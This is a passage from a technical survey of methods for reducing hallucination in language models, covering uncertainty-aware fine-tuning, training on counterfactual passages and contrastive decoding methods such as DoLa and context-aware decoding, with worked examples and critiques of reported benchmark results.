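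The uncertainty-aware loss goes a step further and targets the model's uncertainty directly. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. At each position, let $p$ be the probability of the model's top word and $H$ the entropy of the whole prediction. The loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -p \,\log \tanh(H) & \text{if the top word is wrong} \\ -(1-p)\,\log\left(1 - \tanh(H)\right) & \text{if the top word is right} \end{cases}$$

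averaged separately over the wrong and the right positions. The function tanh squeezes the entropy into the range from 0 to 1. In the toy example, the top word is Sydney, which is wrong, and the entropy is 0.94, so the loss is 0.15. If the model instead gave Sydney 0.90, Canberra 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, the entropy would be 0.38 and the loss 0.92. Confident mistakes are the expensive ones.

This formula uses the reference answer only to check whether the model's top word is right. When that word is wrong, the loss lowers the model's confidence in it without specifically raising the probability of the right word. This should limit how many unknown facts the model learns, and the results are consistent with that. On TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 70.5% to 65.3%, while accuracy with the uncertainty-aware loss was 71.1%.

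Krishnan and colleagues mainly wanted better confidence estimates. On CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, the new loss reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) to 0.009, compared with 0.034 for ordinary fine-tuning. On TriviaQA the error fell only from 0.241 to 0.209, leaving the model's confidence about 21 percentage points off on average. A common way to detect hallucinations is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. With the new loss, this measure ranked wrong answers above right ones more reliably on CoQA (0.774 compared with 0.689, where 0.5 is chance), but was barely more reliable on TriviaQA (0.842 compared with 0.837). The fine-tuned model still answers every question, so a developer who wants it to abstain has to choose a confidence threshold and check it on questions from the intended use.

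### Error rates reported by developers

The day after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's tests had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. An error rate is hard to interpret without the rates of right answers and abstentions. Suppose an older model answers 100 questions and gets 12 wrong and 88 right. A newer model with 4 wrong answers might get the other 96 right, or it might get 80 right and abstain on 16. The first result would mean that the model knows more or recalls better, while the second would mean that it has become more cautious and declines at least four questions that the older model answered correctly.

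Question difficulty matters just as much. Even with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 27.9% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, so a model would have to know much more or abstain very often to reach a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a test that hard.

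## Training a model to answer from a supplied passage

When a model lacks a fact, a search system or a user can supply a passage that contains it. Training can teach the model to answer from that passage, even when it contradicts something the model learned. This makes answers more faithful to the passage, but whether they are also more correct depends on the passages supplied.

### Building a conflict between passage and memory

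Training on ordinary passages teaches a model little about whether to follow the passage or its own memory. Suppose a passage says that the footballer Bobby Moore was British, and the model already gives "British" a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy loss is 0.11 even if the model ignores the passage. If the passage says "American" instead, a model that ignores it might give that answer a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. The model can lower this loss only by using the passage. Researchers therefore train models on counterfactual passages, which contradict well-known facts.

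One way to make a passage that gives a false answer is to swap a name in a true one. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a true description of a popular subject, then replaced every variant of the answer's name in the text. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the fact first, then had GPT-4o write a passage around the false version.

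A swapped passage can contain clues that something is wrong. For example, it might call Moore an American and then describe his years as captain of England. A passage written around the false fact can be coherent throughout. This helps explain why models often kept to their trained answer in the earlier experiment with swapped names but nearly always followed the passage in the experiment with coherent false passages. According to Huang, the second team attributed part of the difference to how persuasive their passages were. A method that gains a lot on swapped names may therefore have much less to gain on coherent passages.

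Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, instead looked for natural conflicts between a model's own answers and accurate passages. They asked the model each question several times without a passage and kept its most common answer if it appeared at least half the time. They then selected about 7,300 questions for which two other models both classified this answer as contradicting the supplied passage. Because the passages in this test, called CoFaithfulQA, are accurate, the faithful answer is also the correct one.

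### Fine-tuning on counterfactual passages

The simplest training method reuses the Faithful Finetuning loss for answering from a fact, $-\log p(a \mid q, c)$. Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is now a passage that may be false, and $a$ is the answer the passage gives. Two early methods, KAFT and DisentQA, fine-tuned small models such as T5 on counterfactual passages, according to *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024).

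ParamMute adds a second loss, which asks for the answer to be much more probable with the passage than without it:

$$L_{margin} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log p(a \mid q, c) + \log p(a \mid q)\right)$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the passage and 0.6 without it, and the margin γ is 1, the loss is 0.71. Raising the first probability to 0.9 lowers the loss only to 0.59, but cutting the second to 0.3 instead lowers it to 0.02. The loss therefore rewards making the answer less probable without the passage, even when the answer is correct. The trained model did assign extremely low probabilities to correct answers when it had no passage, although ParamMute also switches off eight feed-forward layers, which contributes to the effect. This loss is suitable only for a model that will always have a passage.

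### Preferring the passage's answer to the remembered one

Context-DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of answers. In one example, the question is who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship, and the passage falsely describes Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The preferred answer is Komšić, reasoned from the passage, and the rejected answer is Charles III, reasoned from the real facts.

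Bi and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, ConFiQA, which consists of swapped passages. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the passage's answer. A response did not count if it also named the real answer or denied the passage's answer.

| Model | One-step questions: untrained | One-step: supervised | One-step: Context-DPO | Several altered facts: untrained | Several altered facts: Context-DPO |
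|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, but that does not seem to have happened here. Bi and colleagues found that words specific to the passage's answer scored 16.8 to 21.0 points higher after training.

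The gains are large, but the abstract's figure of 280% for Qwen2 makes them look larger because it averages the relative gains on three parts of the benchmark, and the biggest comes from the part where the untrained model scored only 10%. Untrained models' scores also vary widely between papers. On the one-step questions, untrained Llama 3 8B scored 35.8% here, 26.2% in the ParamMute experiments and 69.7% in those of Si and colleagues, whose scoring rules differ somewhat.

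Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is not enough because their supervised baseline gave weak results. Other researchers got much better results with supervised fine-tuning, so the weak results are probably due to how Bi and colleagues trained the baseline.

### Rewarding answers that the passage supports

Si and colleagues use reinforcement learning in their method, CANOE. They generated 10,000 questions with passages, half of them counterfactual. Of the rest, 2,000 have a plain true passage, 2,000 require two to four steps of reasoning, and 1,000 combine up to three passages. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, adds up three rewards of one point each:

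- The short answer exactly matches the reference.
- The model reaches the right short answer when it sees its own full-sentence answer in place of the passage.
- The response has the required format.

The second reward checks long answers without a human or a separate judge. When Si and colleagues used ordinary GRPO instead, the model learned to copy fragments of the passage, and GPT-4o's quality score for its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5. With all three rewards, the score rose to 79.7. However, the second reward only checks that the long answer leads to the right short one, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail elsewhere in the answer.

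The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B. FiQA has the same questions as ConFiQA but true passages. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test in which the passage supports a false option, and choosing that option counts as correct. FollowRAG uses search results, which may not contain the answer.

| Training | ConFiQA | FiQA | FaithEval | FollowRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
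| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 59.5 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 |

CANOE improved substantially on all four tests. The other two methods improved clearly only on ConFiQA, barely changed on FiQA, and got worse on FaithEval and FollowRAG. ConFiQA somewhat favors CANOE, because Si and colleagues built their training data from the same 41 kinds of fact as ConFiQA and chose popular subjects in the same way. FaithEval and FollowRAG are better tests of whether the training generalizes.

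The FiQA result suggests that much of the gain from CANOE comes from better reading, reasoning and phrasing, rather than better handling of conflicts. The passages in FiQA are true, so the model's errors before training mostly reflect poor reading, poor reasoning or badly phrased answers.

In an ablation, Si and colleagues replaced the 5,000 counterfactual training examples with true ones. Average accuracy on the short-answer tests was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method and 51.9% before training. Training without false passages therefore kept three quarters of the gain, even though several of the tests use false passages.

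BALTO, the 2026 reinforcement learning method that gives credit to single words, also raised accuracy on ConFiQA. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the idea behind CANOE's second reward to train a hallucination detector. The detector earns a point if its explanation helps a weaker model reach the right verdict.

### Copying a teacher's uncertainty

Distillation is a gentler way to train for faithfulness. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that cross-entropy makes models overconfident because it treats one word as right and every alternative as wrong. They add a second term, in which the target is the full set of probabilities $p^{teacher}$ from a larger model:

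$$L = -\log p(y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_i p^{teacher}_i \log p_i$$

In the toy example about Australia's capital, a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. The second term is lowest when the smaller model gives the same three probabilities, so it doesn't push Canberra's probability all the way to 1. If the teacher gave Sydney the highest probability, the term would train the smaller model to make the same mistake.

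Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models on general instructions and tested them on summarizing news articles, not on question answering. A classifier scored how well each article supported its summary. On the harder of two news datasets, the best distilled version of each model scored higher than the version with ordinary fine-tuning, with 76.2 versus 73.8 for Llama 2 7B, 80.9 versus 79.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 77.6 versus 76.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the other dataset, the gains were 0.2 to 1.4 points.

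These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, which was often more than a point, and each is the best result from three settings of α. A second measure of hallucination got worse in some cases. Distillation is easy to try for a developer who already has a good larger model, but the evidence that it reduces hallucination is weak.

### Passage training compared with context-aware decoding

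Context-aware decoding needs no training. It compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and favors words that the passage makes more probable. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared it with Context-DPO and CANOE on the same models and data. The table also includes AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the strength of the contrast. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, and the ConFiQA figures are averages over its three parts. The version of SQuAD used here also contains conflicting passages.

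| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ConFiQA / SQuAD | Qwen3 8B: ConFiQA / SQuAD | Mistral 7B: ConFiQA / SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 / 64.5 | 66.1 / 63.8 | 40.6 / 56.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 34.8 / 60.3 | 64.5 / 63.6 | 32.6 / 51.4 |
| AdaCAD | 48.6 / 66.4 | 71.2 / 72.6 | 43.8 / 61.6 |
| Context-DPO | 79.7 / 64.4 | 65.9 / 63.8 | 54.0 / 56.6 |
| CANOE | 81.1 / 65.4 | 87.3 / 69.4 | 88.1 / 57.8 |

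On ConFiQA, CANOE beats both decoding methods by a wide margin, but the trained methods were trained on ConFiQA's training questions. On SQuAD, AdaCAD beats CANOE on all three models, by 1.0 to 3.8 points. Qwen3 8B's scores were almost the same on every test after Context-DPO training, so that run probably changed the model very little and is weak evidence about the method.

The results for plain context-aware decoding are suspiciously poor. Lee, Park and Lim (*Two Views, Two Strengths*, 2026) tuned the method's strength on separate questions and found that the method raised the average ConFiQA score across six models, including versions of these three, from 63.1 to 66.6. They did not test any trained methods.

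The ParamMute experiments provide a second comparison, on Llama 3 8B. The decoding method is COIECD, another variant of context-aware decoding. The first two columns are averages over the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong.

| Method | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Gives the remembered answer (%) | Gives the passage's answer, one-step ConFiQA (%) |
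|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 10.3 | 71.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 82.0 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 81.8 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 81.2 |

COIECD helped greatly with swapped names but not with natural conflicts. Training helped with both, but by only 2 to 6 points on natural conflicts. ParamMute's more elaborate training barely improved on KAFT, which uses counterfactual passages and ordinary fine-tuning.

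Training has performed better when the test resembles the training data, and it has a modest advantage on natural conflicts. For other kinds of passages, an adaptive decoding method is the better first choice, since it did better on SQuAD and requires no training.

### Whether the model will repeat false passages

A model trained to follow passages can repeat false ones, and counterfactual benchmarks reward it for doing so. Context-DPO raised Llama 2's score on one such benchmark to 92.3%, which is the share of questions the model answered falsely. On FaithEval, CANOE raised the share of cases in which Llama 3 chose the false option from 52.0% to 74.6%.

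Bi and colleagues also tested whether Context-DPO makes a model lose facts it had already learned. On TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, the training changed MC1 by between −2.0 and +0.6 points on the four models. Si and colleagues likewise report that CANOE kept its accuracy on FaithEval questions without the passages. These checks show that the models retain the facts, but not that they will use them to reject a false passage. GPT-4o, which had no such training, answered 96.3% of the FaithEval questions correctly without a passage, but when given the passage it chose the passage's false option 47.5% of the time.

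There is also some evidence that this training can make a model rely too much on its input. In synthetic experiments, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that this happened quickly when a model was fine-tuned on counterfactual examples, and that accuracy on one group of questions fell as training continued.

Training a model to always follow the passage improves its accuracy only if the passages are right more often than the model's memory. Suppose a model would answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly from memory, 95% of the passages are right, and the two kinds of error are independent, as might happen with a small model reading a company's checked manuals. Always following the passage corrects 285 wrong answers and spoils 35 right ones. If memory is right 97% of the time and only 90% of the passages are, as might happen with a large model reading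 random web pages about well-known facts, it corrects 27 answers and spoils 97. A developer can estimate both accuracies from a few hundred questions before training.

Most benchmarks cannot settle this question because they only reward answers that follow the passage. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticizes NQ-Swap, a widely used set of swapped passages, for this. It points to ClashEval as a test that covers both conflicts where the passage is right and conflicts where the model's own knowledge is right. The main experiments on Context-DPO, CANOE and ParamMute do not include ClashEval.

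A developer can limit the damage by training only on true passages, which the CANOE ablation suggests keeps most of the benefit. Another option is to train the model to rely on the passage only under certain conditions. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in common instruction datasets depend on the supplied text, and that marking those examples with a special indicator improved performance on tasks that do. An application could add a similar indicator only for trusted sources, although the experiment did not test false passages.

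A third option is to detect the conflict and tell the user. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a small classifier on Llama 3.1's activations to predict whether a statement contradicts the model's memory. The classifier was right 87.5% of the time on ConFiQA and 82.2% on SQuAD, though it was trained on neither. The paper uses these predictions to make the model follow the passage more closely, but an application could also use them to decide when to show both answers.

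### When the passage does not contain the answer

Search systems often return passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. Models that haven't been trained for this handle such passages badly. Lee and colleagues gave their six models FaithEval passages that lacked the answer and told them to reply "unknown" in such cases. The models did so only 44.1% of the time.

Training on passages that always contain the answer could make a model worse at admitting when a passage doesn't. All of CANOE's training questions have an answer in the passage, so the model never earns the accuracy reward for saying that the answer is missing. Si and colleagues did not test CANOE on FaithEval's unanswerable questions. The closest test they ran is FollowRAG, where CANOE raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 45.3% to 50.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the same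 questions cut Llama's accuracy to 21.0% and Qwen's to 41.7%. But FollowRAG counts only right answers, so it doesn't show whether a model that found no answer in the passage said so or made one up.

To build its fine-tuning data, *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for using context, first asked each model questions without a passage and kept the ones it answered correctly. It paired these questions with irrelevant passages or no passage, and trained the model to give its remembered answer. Other examples had counterfactual passages, and the target was the passage's answer. The model therefore has to judge whether a passage is relevant before following it.

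Answering from memory when the passage is irrelevant suits a general assistant. A company that wants answers only from its own documents should train the model on the same irrelevant passages, but with a target reply saying that the document does not contain the answer.

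## Correcting word choices during decoding

Hu and colleagues argued that decoding methods only suppress unfaithful output. Most of these methods compare a preferred prediction for the next word with a deliberately worse one, called the reference.

### The contrastive score

Huang gives a general form for the score of a candidate word $w$:

$$s(w) = a \log p_{+}(w) - b \log p_{-}(w)$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the preferred prediction, $p_{-}$ is the reference, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. If both weights are 1, a word's new probability is proportional to $p_{+}/p_{-}$, so its probability under the preferred prediction matters only relative to its probability under the reference.

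This ratio is unreliable for improbable words. Suppose that in the toy example about Australia's capital the model also gives Vienna a probability of 0.001, and the reference gives it 0.00001. The ratio is 100, which would put Vienna far ahead of every sensible answer. Decoders therefore consider only words that pass a cutoff:

$$p_{+}(w) \ge c \, \max_v p_{+}(v)$$

The usual value of $c$ is 0.1. With Sydney at 0.50, a word needs a probability of at least 0.05, so Vienna is excluded. The cutoff also keeps easy words from being replaced. If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.96, no other word can pass, so decoding still selects "of" even if the reference gives it the same probability and the contrast between them is zero.

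The methods differ mainly in their reference:

| Method | Reference |
|---|---|
| Original contrastive decoding | A smaller model |
| DoLa | An earlier layer of the same model |
| Context-aware decoding | The same model without the passage |
| DeCoRe | The same model with the attention heads that retrieve earlier text masked |
| Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) | A model made to hallucinate |

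Contrastive decoding amplifies whatever the main model has and the reference model lacks, which may not be truthfulness. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the original contrastive decoding method on TruthfulQA, with LLaMA 33B as the main model and LLaMA 7B as the reference. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and they suspect that the larger model was better at following this instruction, so the contrast made the reply more probable.

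### Contrasting layers with DoLa

Applying the matrix that normally produces the logits to the vector from an earlier layer gives a draft of the prediction. In LLaMA 7B, Chuang and colleagues found that the drafts for names and dates often kept changing in the top layers, while words such as "was" and "the" settled around the middle. They took the late changes as a sign that the upper layers add factual knowledge. DoLa tries to amplify these changes in three steps:

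1. It computes draft predictions from every second layer in a chosen range, such as the upper half of the network.
2. It picks the draft that differs most from the final prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.
3. It divides each allowed word's final probability by its draft probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

In the toy example, an early layer might strongly favor Sydney:

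| Answer | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.66 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Greedy decoding now outputs Canberra. This works only because the early layer was more wrong than the final one. If the early probabilities were 0.30 for Sydney, 0.40 for Canberra and 0.30 for Melbourne, DoLa would raise Sydney to 0.56 and lower Canberra to 0.33. Huang notes that a wrong answer's probability can also grow across layers.

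The early layer may also contain no useful information. If it gives all three cities the same tiny probability, dividing by that probability leaves their proportions unchanged, and DoLa has no effect. If the three probabilities instead grow tenfold between the early and final layers, from 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, DoLa gives each city a probability of one third and discards the final layer's ranking.

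Chuang and colleagues reported the following changes when DoLa replaced ordinary decoding in the first-generation LLaMA models. True×Info here is the percentage of written answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | True×Info | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
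| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

DoLa is best known for raising MC2 by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 changed little except on the smallest model, and the FACTOR gain was close to zero on the largest. The gains in True×Info came partly from answering more often. With DoLa, LLaMA 33B declined to answer 8.2% of the questions, down from 38.1%. More of its answers were both true and informative, but the share of untruthful answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%.

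### A scoring error and ten more models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the MC2 gain came from how the original experiment scored answers. TruthfulQA scoring normally adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which penalizes longer answers. The original experiment skipped the softmax and added up the raw DoLa scores, which were positive, so each extra token raised the total.

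If a true answer has ten tokens, a false one has five, and every token has a raw score of 1, the totals are 10 and 5. MC2 takes the exponential of each total, so the true answer gets more than 99% of the combined weight only because it is longer. On TruthfulQA, this error raises the MC2 score whenever the true answer is the longest.

To confirm the explanation, Da Silva and colleagues left DoLa out altogether. They took the ordinary logits of Llama 1 7B, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and again skipped the softmax:

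| Scoring of Llama 1 7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary logits plus 20, without softmax | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |

Adding a constant, which contains no information about truth, reproduced the published gain almost exactly. Adding a constant also raised the MC2 score of Llama 3 8B from 48.8 to 64.9.

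Chuang and colleagues had disclosed the missing softmax in an appendix, where they reported a corrected MC2 score of 52.2 for the 7B model. They wrote that they left it out only for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the scores were better without it, so the error does not affect their results on FACTOR or on written answers.

Even the corrected gain depends on the cutoff. Da Silva and colleagues found that MC1 improved only with no cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 0.1, MC1 was 25.5, slightly below ordinary decoding, and MC2 was 44.1. Stricter cutoffs raised MC2 again, to as much as 55.6, but MC1 stayed below ordinary decoding. The cutoff makes sense when a model writes its own answer, but in a multiple-choice test it can rule out a whole true answer because of one unexpected word.

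Da Silva and colleagues then tested DoLa on ten models, with correct scoring and with the settings that gave each model its best result. Choosing settings on the test itself favors DoLa. Each cell shows the percentage with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
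| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1, the model family on which Chuang and colleagues developed the method, improved clearly on all three measures. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but lost 3 points on FACTOR. The other models gained at most one point, and both Qwen models scored lower on TruthfulQA. An appendix table instead shows a gain for Qwen 2 7B, but its figures for ordinary decoding are identical to those of a DoLa run elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably a copying error.

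To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa relies on the right answer gaining gradually on the wrong one, but here the early layers did not favor either answer, so DoLa had nothing to correct. This fits the many unchanged scores in the table, since dividing by a flat prediction has no effect. The researchers could not establish why models differ. One possible cause was a second stage of pretraining on cleaner text, which many recent models go through, but OLMo already showed the sudden rise early in its first stage.

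This experiment did not include written answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the True×Info results. But DoLa also barely changed the error rate of Llama 2 7B's written answers in experiments by Tian and colleagues. A developer with a current model should expect no benefit from DoLa unless a test on that model shows one.

### Contrasting with and without a passage

Context-aware decoding has a clearer basis for its contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model once with the supplied passage and once without it, then combine the two sets of logits:

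$$z = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}$$

In one example, a passage states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", because its training data is older. Suppose the probability of "Two" is 0.80 without the passage and 0.50 with it, while "Three" rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and all other answers together stay at 0.10. With α = 1, the new probability of each answer is proportional to the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without it. This raises "Three" to 0.80 and lowers "Two" to 0.16.

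The weight on the passage-based prediction is always one more than the weight on the reference. If the passage makes no difference, the two terms in α cancel and the model answers as usual, whereas DoLa's equal weights would give every word the same score. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses this safer form as its general definition of contrastive decoding.

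On the swapped passages of NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 30B's share of exact answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. On true passages, the share rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. LLaMA 30B had no instruction training and used passages badly to begin with. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on true ones. Shi and colleagues attribute that drop to FLAN-T5 having seen the true-passage dataset in training. Whatever the cause, context-aware decoding has little to correct in a model that already follows its passage, as current models mostly do.

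The best strength also varies. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for passages that contradict the model's memory, but developers rarely know in advance whether a passage will contradict it. AdaCAD sets the strength for each prediction according to how much the model's outputs with and without the passage differ. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that uses misleading, irrelevant passages as the reference, so that the contrast raises the probability of words that depend specifically on the relevant passage.

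No setting of α protects against a false passage. If the passage contains a wrong date, it may raise that date's probability more than any other word's, so the contrast will promote the date.

### Training the reference

ICD subtracts the predictions of a reference model that has been made to hallucinate. According to Huang, this reference can be produced with a prompt that induces hallucination or by training a separate model. Suppose a reference trained on false answers assigns a probability of 0.80 to Sydney and 0.10 to each of the other two cities. With equal weights, the contrast raises Canberra's probability from 0.40 to 0.71 and lowers Sydney's from 0.50 to 0.11.

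The trained version combines training with decoding. Like unlikelihood training and DPO, it needs a set of false answers, a loss and a training run. The wrong answers in HaluEval would be suitable material. Unlikelihood training and DPO change the weights of the model that answers, while ICD changes only the reference model. The developer can therefore adjust the strength of the contrast afterwards or switch it off, but using it requires a second prediction for every word.

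A reference trained on false answers also learns wording that correct answers share. In the Midland Trail example, a reference trained to answer "U.S. Highway 70" also learns to start its answers with "U.S. Highway". The contrast then penalizes that opening, even though the right answer, U.S. Highway 60, starts the same way. Huang points to a related risk, that a weakened reference may have lost ordinary language ability as well as factual accuracy. The contrast would then raise the probability of words merely because they are grammatical. ICD therefore needs the same checks as fine-tuning, above all a test on questions that differ from its training data.

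### Adding a bonus for words in the passage

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the subtraction with a bonus. The simplest version adds a fixed amount to the logit of every token that appears in the passage. The idea comes from text watermarking, which makes machine-written text detectable by slightly favoring certain words.

If a passage mentions Canberra but not the other cities, a bonus of 1 raises Canberra's probability in the toy example from 0.40 to 0.64. But if the passage says that Sydney is the largest city and Canberra the capital, both get the bonus and Sydney stays ahead. Two refinements are meant to improve on this. The context-aware version makes the bonus larger when the passage changes the model's prediction more. The token-aware version also gives more of the bonus to words the model's attention focuses on and words whose meaning is close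 to that of the passage as a whole.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions. In NQ-Synth the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, and in NQ-Swap the passage contradicts it.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: NQ-Synth | Llama 3 8B: NQ-Swap | Llama 2 13B: NQ-Synth | Llama 2 13B: NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 44.9 |
| AdaCAD | 48.4 | 86.5 | 39.7 | 74.2 |
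| COIECD | 32.1 | 6.3 | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed bonus | 73.1 | 34.9 | 56.0 | 26.0 |
| Token-aware bonus | 73.4 | 32.4 | 64.0 | 11.1 |

The bonus worked best when the passage and the model's memory agreed, but much worse than AdaCAD when they conflicted. Because the bonus has a fixed size, it cannot overcome a large enough lead for the remembered answer. A contrast subtracts the model's preference for that answer, however strong. When the passage and memory agree, though, this subtraction can weaken the right answer.

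These results don't show how much the bonus improves on ordinary decoding, because the main comparison doesn't include it. The scores for COIECD also look too low. It did far better on swapped names in the ParamMute experiments, so Zhang and colleagues may not have run it under suitable conditions.

Human raters scored 200 outputs per method for faithfulness, half of them summaries. The token-aware version received 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for context-aware decoding. The bonus is therefore a reasonable candidate for summaries and for passages that seldom contradict the model, but a poor choice for getting a model to use new information, which is the main purpose of context-aware decoding.

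### Checking and rewriting the draft

The methods so far choose each word once and never return to it. If the model has already written the wrong name, a better choice of the next word only continues a sentence about the wrong person. Token-Guard, from Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, can rewrite what it has written:

1. A prompt tells the model to rely on the input and fixes the form of the answer.
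2. Each candidate token gets a score that combines its probability (40%) with the similarity between its activations and the average activations of the text so far (60%). Tokens below 0.4 drop out.
3. The remaining tokens form segments, which Token-Guard scores for reliability, smoothness and similarity to the input. It keeps segments above 0.75, rewrites the weakest spot in those between 0.55 and 0.75, and discards the rest.
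4. It assembles segments into complete answers and checks them again. If no answer passes, it starts over or replies "cannot answer".

None of these scores measures truth directly. If the activations for Sydney and Canberra both have a similarity of 0.8 to the preceding text, Sydney scores 0.68 and Canberra 0.64, so both pass and the wrong answer still ranks higher. Any token with a similarity above 0.67 passes, however low its probability. The checks can catch a word that doesn't fit its context, but a plausible false answer can pass because it fits well.

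Token-Guard's reported gains are nevertheless large. On seven question sets, most of which include a passage, it raised the average F1 score from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3 8B. Step-by-step reasoning scored 34.6 and 45.1 in about a twelfth of the time Token-Guard took. Zhu and colleagues did not compare Token-Guard with DoLa or context-aware decoding.

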